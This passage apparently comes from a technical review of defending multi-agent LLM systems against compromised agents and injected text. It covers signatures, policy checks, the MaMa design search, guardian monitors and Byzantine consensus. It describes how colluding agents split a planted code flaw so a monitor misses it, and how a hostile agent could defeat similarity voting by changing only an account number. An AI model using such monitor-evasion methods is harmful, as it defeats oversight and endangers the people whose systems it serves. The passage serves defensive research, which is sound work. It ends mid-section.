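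| Detection of unusual communication | 28% to 4.5%, for attacks on the orchestrator's coordination | Notices odd messages, but not a normal approval at the normal time |

Attacks through messages between agents succeeded 31% of the time with or without the filters, even though the filters checked every message. This may be because hostile text is harder to recognise once an agent has rephrased it.

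Tool limits and detection of unusual communication would both keep working if the Planner were compromised, because they run outside it. They would force the attacker to act through the Payer and follow the desk's usual routine. This would rule out some attacks, such as having the Planner contact an agent it never normally talks to, but it would not stop the Planner from approving a fraudulent invoice, since approving invoices is part of its job.

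### A signature on a false approval

Signing gave the largest improvement in the table, but a compromised sender defeats it more completely than the other defences. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. It shows which agent sent a message and that the message hasn't been changed since, so it protects the Planner if an attacker alters the Reader's report on the way. Paul and Nandy attribute the improvement to the fact that injected instructions can't forge a signature. But an agent that has been fooled by a document, or that works for the attacker, signs its messages with its real key, so its signatures are valid.

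*Signed but Not Safe* (2026) measures this weakness with signed lists of requirements that one agent hands to another. When the researchers injected hostile text before the signing step, every violation in all four model families they tested came from a list that was already corrupt when the agent signed it. Extra checks before signing stopped every unsafe action in the three main families, but also refused 11% to 46% of harmless requests.

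Software checks signatures reliably, unlike language models. In *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents requests with invalid proofs of authority. Two models requested the protected action anyway in 52% and 54% of trials, but a simple program in front of the tool blocked every such request. The program could still let through a false claim if a compromised signer supplied a valid proof.

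Zhu and colleagues therefore ask how many signers an attacker would have to compromise to produce a valid proof of a false claim. On the invoice desk, the attacker would have to compromise one agent if the Payer needs only the Planner's signature, and two if the agent that checks suppliers must also sign. The second signature adds little protection if the same document can hijack both agents.

Safin and colleagues tested which checks stop a compromised sender. They replaced the Validator with a script that forged approvals, and gave the attacker the signing key. Before acting, the Executor could check for a signed token tied to the task, consult a separate policy on which actions are allowed, or do both. Every unsafe action went through when the Executor made no checks or checked only the token. The policy alone blocked all of them, even though the script still approved everything. This test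 used only 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe.

The policy worked because it checked the action itself and did not rely on the Validator's assessment. A second, handwritten version, which listed the kinds of action allowed on each resource, classified all 60 tasks correctly. Theft from the invoice desk would be harder to catch, because paying invoices is allowed and only the account number is wrong. The policy would need a list of suppliers' accounts that the Planner can't edit. Even then, a hostile Planner could pay a real supplier twice, or pay an accomplice who is on the list.

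*PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) takes a similar approach to the claims agents make to each other, and assumes an attacker who fully controls the sender. For example, an agent that says a person approved a refund has to attach a record of the approval from a log it can't write to. A separate service keeps the log and holds all the keys. In a test with 712 false claims, the receiver accepted ten, all of which cited something that had been true but no longer was. Models of six existing protocols, some of which use signatures, each accepted between 504 and 712 of the claims.

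The service that keeps the log has to be trustworthy, and a compromised agent can still request anything its permissions cover. In Ghosh's main example, a person has approved refunds of up to $200 on one order, and the agent requests $120. A hostile agent could request at most $200, and only for that order and within the hour the approval lasts. The invoice desk would get the same protection only if an employee approved limits for each supplier in advance, which is some of the work the agents were meant to save.

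## Do systems designed for compromised agents also resist weaker attacks?

Most of the defences so far were additions to an existing system. MaMa instead searches for a better system design, testing each candidate against a simulated attacker. Nöther and colleagues then tested the finished designs against attacks that the search hadn't used, including injected text. This is the most direct test of their claim that planning for a compromised agent also covers weaker attackers. The protection carried over very well in one workplace, partly in a second and hardly at all in a third.

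### A game in which the designer moves first

MaMa stands for Meta-Adversary-Meta-Agent. The Meta-Agent is a language model that designs systems of agents, and the Meta-Adversary is another model that attacks them.

Nöther and colleagues treat the design problem as a Stackelberg security game, in which a defender commits to a move and an attacker sees it before responding. For example, the defender might decide where to post guards, and the attacker studies the guards before choosing a target. Similarly, a company has to build its invoice desk first, and a thief who learns how the desk works can then choose which agent to corrupt.

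The designer looks for the system a_β that solves

maximise E[q(τ_β) + η s(τ_α)] over a_β

where a_α is the attacked system that results from the attacker's best response to a_β. The first term, q(τ_β), is the quality of the system's work when nobody attacks it. The second, s(τ_α), is its safety under attack, and η sets how much safety counts relative to quality.

Suppose one version of the invoice desk scores five for quality, but a hostile Planner can bring its safety down to one. A second version has an extra agent that approves payments. It is slower and scores four for quality, but no single hostile agent can push its safety below three. With η at 1, as in the experiments, the second version scores higher, 7 to 6. With η at 0.25, the first scores higher, 5.25 to 4.75. The company has to decide how much inconvenience to accept for safety when it sets η.

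### How the search works

Nobody can calculate the attacker's best response exactly, so MaMa approximates it by trial and error. Each round has four steps:

1. The designer takes an earlier design from an archive and makes one change, such as adding an agent, rewriting an agent's instructions, changing who speaks next or writing a new tool.
2. The new system does its ordinary work ten times without an attacker, and a judge model scores the quality.
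3. The attacker makes 25 attempts. In each one it reviews the most damaging attacks so far, picks an agent and a harmful goal, and writes the agent's new instructions. The system runs once with the hostile agent in place, and another judge scores its safety.
4. The design goes into the archive with its scores and the five most damaging attacks, so that the designer can respond to them in later rounds.

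After 25 rounds, MaMa returns the design with the highest combined score. GPT-5.1 was the designer, Qwen3 32B was the attacker, and the agents in the systems ran on Llama 3.3 70B. The search took two to nearly five days per workplace on two Nvidia H200 processors.

The designer usually builds on its best work, but not always. If the archive holds n designs and design i has a combined score of r_i, the probability of choosing it is

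P_i = λ/n + (1 − λ) × exp(γ(r_i − r_max)) / Σ_j exp(γ(r_j − r_max))

where r_max is the best score so far. The first part gives every design an equal chance, and the second favours high scores. With the paper's settings (λ = 0.3 and γ = 3) and two designs that score 8 and 7, the designer chooses the better one 82% of the time. The other 18% allows for a weaker design that might become the best after one more change.

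The archive initially contains the simple systems with limited tools described earlier. When Nöther and colleagues started from an empty archive, MaMa still found strong designs, but it took longer and the results were slightly worse.

### What the designs look like

In many of the designs MaMa found, no action happens until one agent requests it, another drafts it, and a third approves it. On the invoice desk, the Planner would request a payment, the Payer would prepare it, and a new Approver would release it. A hostile Planner would then have to deceive two honest agents, and a hostile Approver could approve only what the others proposed.

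How well this works depends on what enforces the approval. A hostile Payer that has only been told to wait for the Approver can send the money without waiting. It can't do this if the payment tool won't run without a recorded approval, because the attacker in this threat model can't change tools. MaMa's designer can write such tools, including ones that count votes, and the tools can keep their records on a shared scratchpad. But any agent with access to the scratchpad's save function can overwrite a note, so a Payer with that access could record an approval itself.

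The agents also monitor each other and try to repair damage. For example, if one sends spam, the others notice and send an apology. This helps somewhat after an embarrassing email, but it would not recover money sent to a thief. Other additions, such as a Checklist Agent that tracks finished tasks, have nothing to do with security.

MaMa's design made all four workplaces much safer under attack. The table gives average safety scores for the five most damaging of 25 attacks by one compromised agent, first for the original system and then for MaMa's design with different models.

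| Workplace | Original system | MaMa, same models | MaMa, Gemma 3 27B as attacker | MaMa, GPT-5-mini as agents | MaMa, both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 1.66 | 3.81 | 4.13 | 3.90 | 3.73 |
| Personal assistant | 1.53 | 3.75 | 3.86 | 4.60 | 3.86 |
| Financial articles | 2.46 | 4.26 | 4.26 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Software | 3.20 | 4.63 | 4.00 | 4.66 | 4.80 |

The lowest score for a MaMa design, 3.73, is above the highest score for an original system. In the financial and software workplaces, the MaMa designs under attack were nearly as safe as the original systems with no attacker. Work quality stayed about the same in travel planning and rose in the other three workplaces. It was also close to that of systems from a version of the search that ignored safety.

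The protection isn't specific to one attacking model. Gemma did noticeably more damage than Qwen3 in only two cases, the software workplace with Llama agents and the personal assistant with GPT-5-mini agents, and in both the safety score stayed well above the original system's. Nöther and colleagues also conclude that stronger models make better use of the defences, but the evidence for this is mixed. Replacing Llama with GPT-5-mini raised the safety score in four of the eight comparisons, lowered it in two and left it unchanged in two.

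### Does the protection carry over to injected text?

The safety scores above come from an attacker who was free to choose any harmful goal. Nöther and colleagues also put MaMa's designs through the two tests described earlier for guardian agents, in which the attacker has to bring about a specified harmful action. The table compares MaMa's success rates with those of the best alternative, which was guardian agents in every case but one. (For injected text in the software workplace, delimiters around the data did slightly better.)

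| Workplace | Compromised agent, best alternative | Compromised agent, MaMa | Injected text, best alternative | Injected text, MaMa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 52.4% | 17.0% | 10.2% | 0.7% |
| Personal assistant | 30.6% | 15.0% | 29.9% | 24.5% |
| Financial articles | 5.6% | 5.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Software | 44.8% | 24.8% | 7.9% | 9.7% |

MaMa did far better than the alternatives against compromised agents in three workplaces. In the fourth, the financial one, the gap was half a point, much smaller than the variation between runs. The test counts successes by checking tool calls against fixed rules, so the improvement can't come only from designs that score well with a model judge.

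The results for injected text are less consistent. In travel planning, the attack's success rate fell almost to zero, and the reported average and spread are consistent with a single success across the three runs. Injected text that tells one agent to instruct another is less likely to work when the order has to pass through several agents before anything happens. The financial workplace provides no evidence because injected text could never succeed there.

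In the software workplace, MaMa's design did slightly worse than delimiters, although the difference is within the variation between runs. Injected text succeeded 10.3% of the time against the original system, and the redesign hardly changed that rate, even though it nearly halved the success rate of compromised agents. The attacks that still worked may have used a route that the search never had to close. The set-up may also have contained a mistake. The paper's printed instructions give the designer of the software system the safety criteria for travel planning, which cover spam and unplanned bookings, so the designer may have been working towards the wrong goals. It still got useful feedback, because the judge that scored the software had the right criteria.

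The personal assistant fits the claim least well. MaMa lowered the success rate of injected text from 46% in the original system to 24.5%, only about five points lower than guardians did. After the redesign, injected text succeeded more often than a compromised agent. This doesn't contradict the containment argument, which covers only text that changes the behaviour of agents the attacker could have controlled. An extra approver helps only if it has a trustworthy record to check against. The assistant reads its tasks from a note through a tool, so the task list that an approver compares with a payment may already contain the attacker's order.

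These results support a weaker claim than the one on Nöther's page about MaMa, where a system that is safe under this threat model is expected to be safe against weaker attacks in general. They also leave open whether a strong attacker is the best one to design against. Researchers could test this by running the same search with an attacker that only injects text, then comparing the two sets of designs against both attackers. The designs built for injected text might resist it better and with fewer drawbacks. The published comparisons are with guardians, delimiters and limited tools, none of which had days of automatic redesign behind them, so some of MaMa's advantage may come from the search rather than from the choice of attacker.

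According to the same page, the designs should protect against hallucinations and other accidents. The evidence is indirect. The paper's main text reports that the designs were also safer when nobody attacked them, but a caption in its appendix describes safety without an attacker as stable. Nöther and colleagues didn't test the designs with deliberately planted mistakes.

### More compromised agents

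MaMa designs systems to withstand one compromised agent, but most stayed safe with two or three. Safety often fell steeply after three compromised agents, according to the paper's text, or after four, according to a figure caption. Nöther and colleagues consider this unsurprising because the attacker by then controls more than half of the agents.

The good results with three compromised agents should be read with some caution. If the attacker controls the agents that request, draft and approve an action, the three-step arrangement offers no protection. The designs may have resisted the attacks because they had further safeguards, but the attacker may also have failed to find the right three agents. If four agents are more than half of the team, the team has at most seven. There are 35 ways to choose three agents from seven, so 25 attempts can't cover every combination even once, let alone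 test several plans for each. The attacking model also has to write coordinated instructions for all three agents. A larger budget of compromised agents therefore makes the attacker more powerful in theory but the search less thorough.

Nöther and colleagues tried designing for three compromised agents from the start, as a cautious company might. The quality of the personal assistant's work fell from 3.4 to 1.5, while its safety score rose only from 4.0 to 4.2. The quality score reflects how many of its assigned tasks the assistant completes, so an assistant scoring 1.5 is close to useless. With quality and safety weighted equally, the total fell from 7.4 to 5.7. In the software and financial workplaces, the safety scores were lower than with one attacker.

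The tradeoff is this poor because almost every message is suspect when three agents might be hostile, and the simplest way to be safe is to do very little. For example, an invoice desk can avoid paying thieves by rejecting every invoice.

A company can adjust the balance to some extent after the search, because the archive contains many designs. Nöther and colleagues suggest choosing the one that maximises

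f(q, s) = μq + (1 − μ)s

where q is quality, s is safety under attack, and μ is the weight on quality. A travel agency might choose a high μ and a bank a low one, without repeating several days of computation. They can choose only among designs the search has already found, though, and it looked for those with one particular weighting in mind.

### Guardian agents, the simpler alternative

BAD-ACTS (Nöther et al.) introduced the guardian agent, which stops the run if it sees something malicious. A company can add one to an existing system without any search.

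In that benchmark, guardians reduced a compromised agent's success rate by 63% with Mistral, 55% with Llama-70b, 30% with Command-R and 27% with GPT-4.1, in relative terms. With GPT-4.1, the attack still succeeded about 55% of the time, down from 76%. Guardians were least useful in debates, where they cut success by between 10% and 33%, perhaps because a misleading argument looks much like an honest one. Without an attacker, guardians did not significantly change the average quality score, which was 3.67 with them and 3.56 without them.

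Guardians did much worse in the later MaMa tests, where the relative reduction in attack success was 7% in travel planning, 22% for the personal assistant, 38% for financial articles and 4% for software. Those tests used a Llama model closely related to the one for which guardians had cut success by 55%. However, the hostile agent in BAD-ACTS worked from a standard prompt, while the attacker in the MaMa tests wrote new instructions. The original systems in the MaMa tests also had limited tools, which may have blocked the clumsier attacks before they reached a guardian. Either difference could explain the gap, and both suggest that the BAD-ACTS figures are too optimistic for a company that faces a determined attacker.

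*ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) tested guardians on newer models. In one setting, several agents fix different bugs in the same software. A compromised agent, running on GPT-5.4, also tries to plant a security flaw without anyone noticing. It succeeded 72% of the time without a defence and 12% with a guardian. A simpler monitor, which judges each action without remembering earlier ones, did equally well.

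The same guardian gave no measurable protection against two colluding agents, which succeeded 30% of the time without it and 34% with it. It failed because of how the agents divided the work. In one attack, the first agent moves the code that opens files into a separate function and leaves out the safety check, adding a comment that other code performs it. The second agent then calls the function without making the check. Each change looks reasonable by itself, and the flaw exists only once both are in place.

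*Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) argues for dedicated monitoring agents because a single working agent sees only its part of the conversation and can't detect collusion. But even a monitor that sees the whole conversation can miss collusion if it checks only whether the next action looks harmful. The guardian in Hagag and colleagues' tests keeps a history, and it still missed the colluding pair. MaMa's approvers could have the same weakness, since they too approve one action at a time.

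Monitoring also has drawbacks that an average quality score can hide. In Hagag and colleagues' tests, the simpler monitor wrongly blocked at least one action in 28% of harmless tasks. The agents usually recovered by trying again, so they finished about as many tasks as before. Making the monitor less strict removed these false alarms but raised the compromised agent's success rate from 12% to 30%. Hagag and colleagues warn that their results probably overstate how well the defences work, because the attacks followed fixed templates.

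A guardian may also be unable to observe the internal steps of an agent that belongs to someone else. *MAS-Guard* (2026), a guardrail whose threat model includes both corrupted tool outputs and compromised agents, distinguishes agents whose internal steps it can observe from "opaque" ones. If a supplier provides the invoice desk's translator, for instance, the guardrail might be able to intercept the translator's messages but not observe the steps that led to them.

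### What 25 attempts can miss

The objective refers to the attacker's best response, but MaMa measures only the strongest attacks it finds. If a disastrous attack exists and the attacking model has a 2% chance of finding it on each attempt, 25 independent attempts would all miss it about 60% of the time. Learning from earlier attempts may improve the attacker's odds, or it may lead the attacker to keep refining a mediocre idea.

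Averaging the five worst results can hide a catastrophic failure even when the search finds it. If one attack scores one and the other 24 score five, the five worst average 4.2, which looks like a safe system. For a company whose Planner can empty the bank account, the single worst result matters more than the average. The average can also make a system look less safe than it is, because each attack runs only once and some of the five lowest scores may result from an unlucky run rather than a good attack.

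The judges add some uncertainty. On 50 episodes that humans had also rated, the judges' agreement with the humans was 0.88 for safety and 0.80 for quality, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. That is good agreement, but the search relies on hundreds of scores from the same judges, and the designer could learn to exploit patterns in their scoring. For example, a system that sends spam and then apologises might earn a better safety score, even though the spam still went out.

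The transfer tests vary the attacker and the models but keep the workplaces the same. The printed instructions for the personal assistant's judge list a single set of tasks: pay an electricity bill, add a conference to the calendar and write a shopping list. A design that protects those tasks might not protect an assistant that also books flights. A company would probably have to repeat the design search on its own system, and again after adding an important tool.

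No other group appears to have published a replication of MaMa. *CONTRA* (2026) uses a related automatic search for nearly the opposite purpose, to find harmless-looking settings that lead an agent to behave maliciously. It doesn't test MaMa's designs.

Wang and colleagues took a different approach to compromised agents in SecMAS, where a manager gives each subtask to several agents and a fixed rule selects the answer whose meaning is closest to enough of the others. The rule withstood every attack they optimised against it, while attacks on existing ways of combining answers succeeded up to 100% of the time. It works only if the manager and most agents in each group are honest. On the invoice desk, it could protect the Planner from one hostile Reader among several, but it couldn't protect the Payer from a hostile Planner.

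## What can be guaranteed when some agents are compromised?

A system that survives 25 simulated attacks may still fail against the 26th. A guarantee is stronger because it covers every attack the threat model allows, including those nobody has thought of. Computer scientists have proved such guarantees for groups of machines since 1980. Some carry over to language models, but they usually cover less than a company would want. They may ensure that honest agents agree with each other, or that the chosen answer resembles what honest agents say, but not that the answer is correct.

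### Why three members can't tolerate one liar

Pease, Shostak and Lamport published the basic result in 1980, and in 1982 they retold it as a story about Byzantine generals, some of them traitors. One member of a group sends an order to the others, who can then exchange as many messages as they like. A good protocol should meet two conditions:

1. All honest members make the same decision.
2. If the sender is honest, all honest members follow its order.

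If members don't sign their messages and f of them are hostile, no protocol can guarantee both conditions in a group smaller than 3f + 1.

To see why three members can't tolerate one liar, suppose the Planner sends the order "pay" or "hold" to two agents, A and B, who then tell each other what they heard. A hears "pay" from the Planner, but B reports that the Planner told it "hold". There are two possible explanations:

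- B is lying. The honest Planner said "pay" to both, so A has to pay to meet the second condition.
- The Planner is lying. It said "pay" to A and "hold" to B, and B reported this truthfully.

A receives the same messages either way, so it has to pay in both cases. If the Planner is lying, B has heard "hold" from the Planner and "pay" from A, so by the same reasoning it has to hold. The two honest agents then make different decisions, which breaks the first condition. More rounds of messages don't help, because the liar can keep sending messages that fit the other explanation.

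The argument extends to larger groups. If 3f members could tolerate f liars, then three computers could each run f of the members, and the three computers would tolerate one liar.

Adding a fourth member solves the problem. The Planner now sends its order to A, B and C. Each of them tells the other two what it heard, then follows the majority of the three versions. If C is the liar, A still has "pay" from both the Planner and B. If the Planner is the liar and says "pay" to A and B but "hold" to C, all three have two "pays" and one "hold", so they all pay. Anand and Pappas cite a result that exact agreement with f hostile agents takes at least f + 1 rounds.

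Signatures also solve the problem, because B can't produce a signed "hold" that the Planner never sent. If nobody can forge signatures, honest members can agree however many liars there are. A shared log in which every agent sees the same messages has a similar effect. The 3f + 1 bound therefore matters most when agents exchange private, unsigned messages, as they might if they belong to different companies.

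Neither condition requires the order to be good. These protocols protect a group when a compromised member tells different members different things, but not when it tells everyone the same lie. If a hostile Planner tells every agent to pay a thief, the honest agents will all agree on that order and pay the thief.

### Language models that fail to agree

Berdoz and colleagues tested whether language models can reach agreement without a protocol to force it. Each agent starts with a whole number between 0 and 50. In every round it proposes a number, gives a reason and sees what the others proposed. The game ends when two thirds of the agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. The agents succeed if all the honest ones end with the same number and at least one of them started with it.

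The agents often failed even with no attacker present. Only 41.6% of 600 games with groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents succeeded. Qwen3-14B, the larger of the two models, succeeded 67.4% of the time and Qwen3-8B 15.8%. The success rate fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of sixteen. A warning that hostile agents might be present lowered Qwen3-14B's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

The researchers then added one to four hostile agents to eight honest ones, and even one hostile agent made agreement collapse. Groups with one, two or three hostile agents satisfy the 3f + 1 bound, so a suitable protocol would have succeeded. A group with four has twelve members but would need thirteen.

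Most failed games ran out of time, and the agents rarely settled on an invalid number. On an invoice desk, that would mean unpaid bills rather than stolen money. When there were several hostile agents, the voting rule probably contributed to the timeouts. Eight honest agents on their own need six votes to stop. If hostile agents never vote to stop, two of them raise the requirement to seven of the eight honest votes, and three or four raise it to all eight. The hostile agents were also told to prevent agreement, so we can learn little from the experiment about an attacker who wants the group to settle on a particular number.

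Anand and Pappas found similar failures with fifteen honest agents running on a small Llama model. The bound allows up to seven hostile agents in that case, but agreement often failed with far fewer. At the highest of three settings for the model's randomness, the honest agents agreed in nine of ten games without an attacker but in none with two or four hostile agents, and longer games didn't help.

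These failures don't contradict the classical theorem, which guarantees that a suitable protocol exists, not that any group of agents will eventually agree. The task in both experiments is much easier than the one in the theorem, because each hostile agent sends the same number to everyone, so all the honest agents see the same list. If each honest agent ran a one-line program that took the median of the list, they would all hold the same number after one round, however many hostile agents there were. The difficulty comes from having a language model choose the next number by judgement.

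### Discarding the extremes

Anand and Pappas fixed most of these failures with a filter from the classical literature. Software sorts the proposals and removes the f lowest and the f highest before an honest agent sees them. If f is two and the proposals are 1, 18, 20, 22, 25, 27 and 49, the agent sees only 20, 22 and 25.

The filter removes some honest agents' numbers too, but every number it keeps lies within the range of the honest agents' numbers. Suppose there are at most f hostile agents and the filter keeps a number from one of them. It removed f numbers at least as high as this one, and at most f − 1 of them came from the other hostile agents, so at least one honest agent's number is as high or higher. By the same argument, at least one is as low or lower. An attacker therefore can't move the group outside the honest agents' range.

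With the filter, the agents agreed nearly every time. The designer doesn't need to know the exact number of attackers. When f was set to six but there were only zero, two or four hostile agents, the honest agents agreed in all ten games each time. Without the filter, they agreed in six, three and two games respectively.

These results are measurements rather than guarantees, because the classical proof assumes that honest agents apply a fixed rule to the filtered numbers, such as taking an average, and here a language model chose the next proposal. The filter kept working even with more than seven hostile agents. Anand and Pappas attribute this to weak attackers, who pushed towards the extremes and didn't know about the filter.

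This kind of filter suits quantities such as price estimates, where a value between two honest ones is probably acceptable, but not account numbers, since the median of seven may belong to a stranger.

### Who hears whom

So far we have assumed that every agent hears from every other, but in many systems an agent communicates with only a few others. The classical results then have a second condition, which is that to tolerate B hostile agents, the network must stay connected after the loss of any 2B agents. On an invoice desk where the Reader talks only to the Planner and the Planner only to the Payer, losing the Planner disconnects the Reader from the Payer. That desk can't tolerate even one hostile agent, and adding more Readers wouldn't change this.

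Lee and colleagues adapt these ideas to questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics problems. In their protocol, Self-Anchored Consensus, each agent first writes an answer, then repeats four steps:

1. It sends its current answer to its neighbours.
2. It uses its own model to score their answers from 0 to 1.
3. It discards up to F of the answers that score lower than its own, starting with the lowest.
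4. It writes a new answer based on the rest.

For this to work, the network must be (F + 1)-robust, meaning that of any two separate groups of agents, at least one must contain an agent with F + 1 or more neighbours outside its own group. Each agent can then ignore F neighbours without the network splitting into groups that hear only their own members.

The new protocol was compared with CP-WBFT, an earlier method that relies on the confidence each agent reports in its own answer, which a hostile agent can exploit by claiming to be certain. In one test with seven fully connected agents, four ran on GPT-5, two on a weaker model, and one was hostile. The GPT-5 agents' accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 85% to 17% with CP-WBFT, but only from 83% to 82% with the new protocol.

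In a harder test, four honest agents running on GPT-5.6-sol faced three hostile ones on competition mathematics. The honest agents' accuracy fell from 100% to 10% with CP-WBFT, but only to 93% with the new protocol. The new protocol contained the attack well, but the honest agents would have done better without talking to anyone. Discussion has to bring some benefit to justify the risk, and these agents already knew all the answers. Six rounds of discussion among seven agents also require 91 model calls, compared with seven if each agent answers alone.

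The classical bound requires ten agents to tolerate three hostile ones, but this protocol can work with seven because an honest agent can check a mathematical answer for itself and because the proven guarantee is weaker than agreement. The guarantee is that every answer an agent keeps scores at least as high as the lowest score that agent gives to any reliable agent's answer. A clever false answer can therefore score higher than a true one and mislead the agent without violating the guarantee. The tests used only one kind of hostile agent, which repeated a weak model's answers with false confidence, so they don't show how well the scoring works against more skilled deception.

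### Do the classical guarantees apply at all?

In an April 2026 survey, Chu argues that classical Byzantine fault tolerance guarantees do not apply to networks of LLM-based agents, because the models' outputs are random, their reasoning is opaque, hostile behaviour may emerge gradually, and the number of compromised agents can grow.

The impossibility result applies regardless. If three perfectly reliable machines can't tolerate a liar, three unreliable language models can't either.

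Randomness is an obstacle only if the model itself has to follow the protocol. A company can have ordinary software count votes or discard extreme values, and use the model only to supply proposals. The protocol then runs as the theorem assumes, whatever the model proposes. Gradual change isn't a serious problem either, because classical protocols tolerate hostile members without having to detect them, and the theorem already allows a Byzantine member to behave well for months before it lies.

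Chu's point that the number of hostile agents can grow is much stronger. A protocol for ten members can tolerate three hostile ones but has no guarantee with four. If a hostile agent can persuade or infect others, or if one document can hijack several agents at once, there may be no fixed limit on hostile agents that a protocol can safely assume.

An honest agent that makes a mistake, such as misreading an invoice, also counts towards f if the goal is a correct answer rather than just agreement. Suppose one of ten agents is hostile and each of the other nine is wrong 20% of the time, independently. More than three agents are then faulty about 26% of the time.

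The classical guarantees therefore apply to language models, but only to the part of the system that software controls, and only while no more than f agents are compromised. Whether that limit holds depends on permissions, the variety of models and how the agents influence one another, and the theorems don't cover any of these.

### Choosing the most typical answer

Most agents produce text rather than numbers, and two honest agents rarely use the same words. Wang and colleagues' selection rule, SecMAS, therefore replaces exact agreement with similarity of meaning. Suppose the manager gives a subtask to m agents, of which at most f are hostile. An embedding model turns each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The cosine similarity between two lists measures how close their meanings are, from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction).

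Each response r_k receives the score

S(r_k) = sum of s_kl over the m − f − 2 responses r_l most similar to r_k

where s_kl is the similarity between responses k and l. The manager uses the response with the highest score. The rule comes from federated learning, where many computers train one model together and some may send false updates.

With ten agents, two of them hostile, each response's score is the sum of its similarities to its six nearest neighbours. Only one other response is hostile, so at least five of a hostile response's six neighbours must be honest. Suppose the honest responses have a similarity of 0.9 to each other, and the two hostile ones are identical but have a similarity of only 0.6 to the honest ones. An honest response scores 6 × 0.9 = 5.4, and a hostile one scores 1 + 5 × 0.6 = 4.0. To win, the hostile responses would need a similarity of more than 0.88 to the honest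 ones, so they would have to mean almost the same thing as the honest ones.

Wang and colleagues tested this with ReMA, the attack described earlier that tries out responses on an imitation of the target system and revises them. In each round, a judging model scores the candidates, and the attack keeps the two best and writes four variations of each. Over 15 rounds, this produces 116 candidates for each subtask.

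Each test system had four groups of ten agents, with two hostile agents in one group. ReMA succeeded in up to 100% of tasks when the manager chose the response whose author reported the most confidence, and in up to 99% when the manager summarised all the responses. Removing suspicious responses with an injection detector before summarising helped little, and attacks still succeeded in up to 94% of tasks. Some of ReMA's candidates present a false answer with plausible reasoning and contain no instructions that a detector could find.

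These rates are for an attacker who knows the honest responses, the combining rule and the manager's model. When the attacker knew none of this, ReMA still made the summarising manager give a wrong answer in 61% of news tasks. Against SecMAS, ReMA succeeded in at most 2% of tasks in the main tests, even when the attacker knew the combining rule and optimised against it.

The experiment also shows how misleading a weak attack can be. On finance tasks with a summarising manager, hostile agents following fixed instructions, as in TAMAS, succeeded 18% of the time, while ReMA succeeded 99% with the same number of hostile agents.

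### What the theorem guarantees

Wang and colleagues also prove a guarantee for SecMAS. They assume that honest responses are usually close to the correct answer. A spread parameter σ describes how close, and for any ε between 0 and 1, the probability that an honest response has a similarity above 1 − ε to the correct answer is more than

1 − exp(−ε² / 2σ²)

The theorem then says that the chosen response has a similarity to the correct answer of more than 1 − C²ε, with probability greater than 1 − m × exp(−ε² / 2σ²), where

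C = 1 + 2 × √((m − f − 2) / (m − 2f − 1))

With ten agents, two of them hostile, C is 1 + 2 × √(6/5), or about 3.19, and C² is about 10.2. The gap between the manager's chosen response and the correct answer can therefore be about ten times the gap between the honest responses and the correct answer.

Suppose a company wants the chosen response to have a similarity of at least 0.5 to the correct answer with 90% probability. Then ε can be at most 0.5 / 10.2, or 0.049, and 10 × exp(−ε² / 2σ²) can be at most 0.1, which requires σ to be below about 0.016. Each honest response must therefore have a similarity of more than 0.95 to the correct answer 99% of the time.

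The requirement becomes stricter as the designer allows for more hostile agents:

| Hostile agents allowed for, out of ten | C² | Largest spread σ | Similarity honest responses need, 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 0.018 | 0.944 |
| 2 | 10.2 | 0.016 | 0.951 |
| 3 | 12.8 | 0.013 | 0.961 |
| 4 | 25.0 | 0.007 | 0.980 |

The agents in the experiments probably weren't this consistent. Without an attack, the average quality score for SecMAS was about 0.89, which corresponds to a similarity of about 0.78 between the final answer and the correct one. If honest responses to subtasks were about as close, ε would be 0.22 and the guaranteed similarity would be 1 − 10.2 × 0.22, or about −1.2. Cosine similarity can't go below −1, so the guarantee would rule nothing out. This comparison is rough because final answers may differ from the correct ones more than the subtask responses do. Still,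 it suggests that the evidence for SecMAS comes mostly from the experiments rather than the theorem.

Wang and colleagues found that SecMAS became vulnerable when they set f to one with two hostile agents present, while setting f too high hardly affected quality. They therefore suggest m/2 − 1, which is four for a group of ten. This is sensible in practice, but it makes the theorem's guarantee weakest, as the last row of the table shows. If four agents really are hostile, three of each hostile response's four neighbours are also hostile. In the earlier example, a hostile response would then win with a similarity of just over 0.6 to the honest responses.

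Four hostile agents out of ten is again more than the 3f + 1 bound allows. SecMAS can go further because one honest manager collects all the responses, so the agents don't have to agree among themselves. The size of group needed depends on what the guarantee covers:

| What is guaranteed | Smallest group for f hostile agents | For two |
|---|---|---|
| Honest agents agree, with unsigned messages | 3f + 1 | 7 |
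| Honest agents agree, with signed messages | f + 2 | 4 |
| An honest manager gets the right value by majority vote, if all honest agents report it | 2f + 1 | 5 |
| The SecMAS theorem applies | 2f + 2 | 6 |

### Small changes that matter

Changing the account number in a response may barely change its embedding. Two responses that say "Pay Acme 4,200 euros" and differ only in the account number are almost the same text, so a guaranteed similarity of 0.5, or even 0.95, would not rule out the one with the thief's account number.

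A hostile Reader that knows the honest responses could copy the most typical one and change only the digits. Its response would probably score about as well as the one it copied, because the rule gives typical responses higher scores. Wang and colleagues didn't test this attack. When ReMA promoted a specific false answer, that answer differed substantially from the correct one, and when any wrong answer would do, the judging model rewarded larger differences. The near-zero success rates therefore apply to attacks that change the meaning a lot, which are the ones a similarity rule should catch.

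A second theorem in the same work limits how similar the chosen response can be to the one the attacker wants, but the printed formula can't be right when the attacker's answer is close to the correct one. Suppose the thief's answer has a similarity of 0.99 to the correct answer, and ε is 0.049. The formula puts the chosen response's similarity to the thief's answer below 0.63, but if the manager chooses the correct answer, that similarity is 0.99. The formula seems to need an extra condition, that the attacker's answer differs from the correct one by more than C²ε. In this example, it would then apply only to false answers whose similarity to the correct one is below 0.5.

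An exact vote works better than similarity for account numbers. The company can have each Reader fill in separate fields for the supplier, amount and account, then have software choose the value that most Readers report for each field. If eight of ten Readers are honest and read the account number correctly, the correct number wins by eight votes to two. Similarity is more useful for free text, such as a contract summary, where small differences in wording don't matter.

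### Where voting can't help

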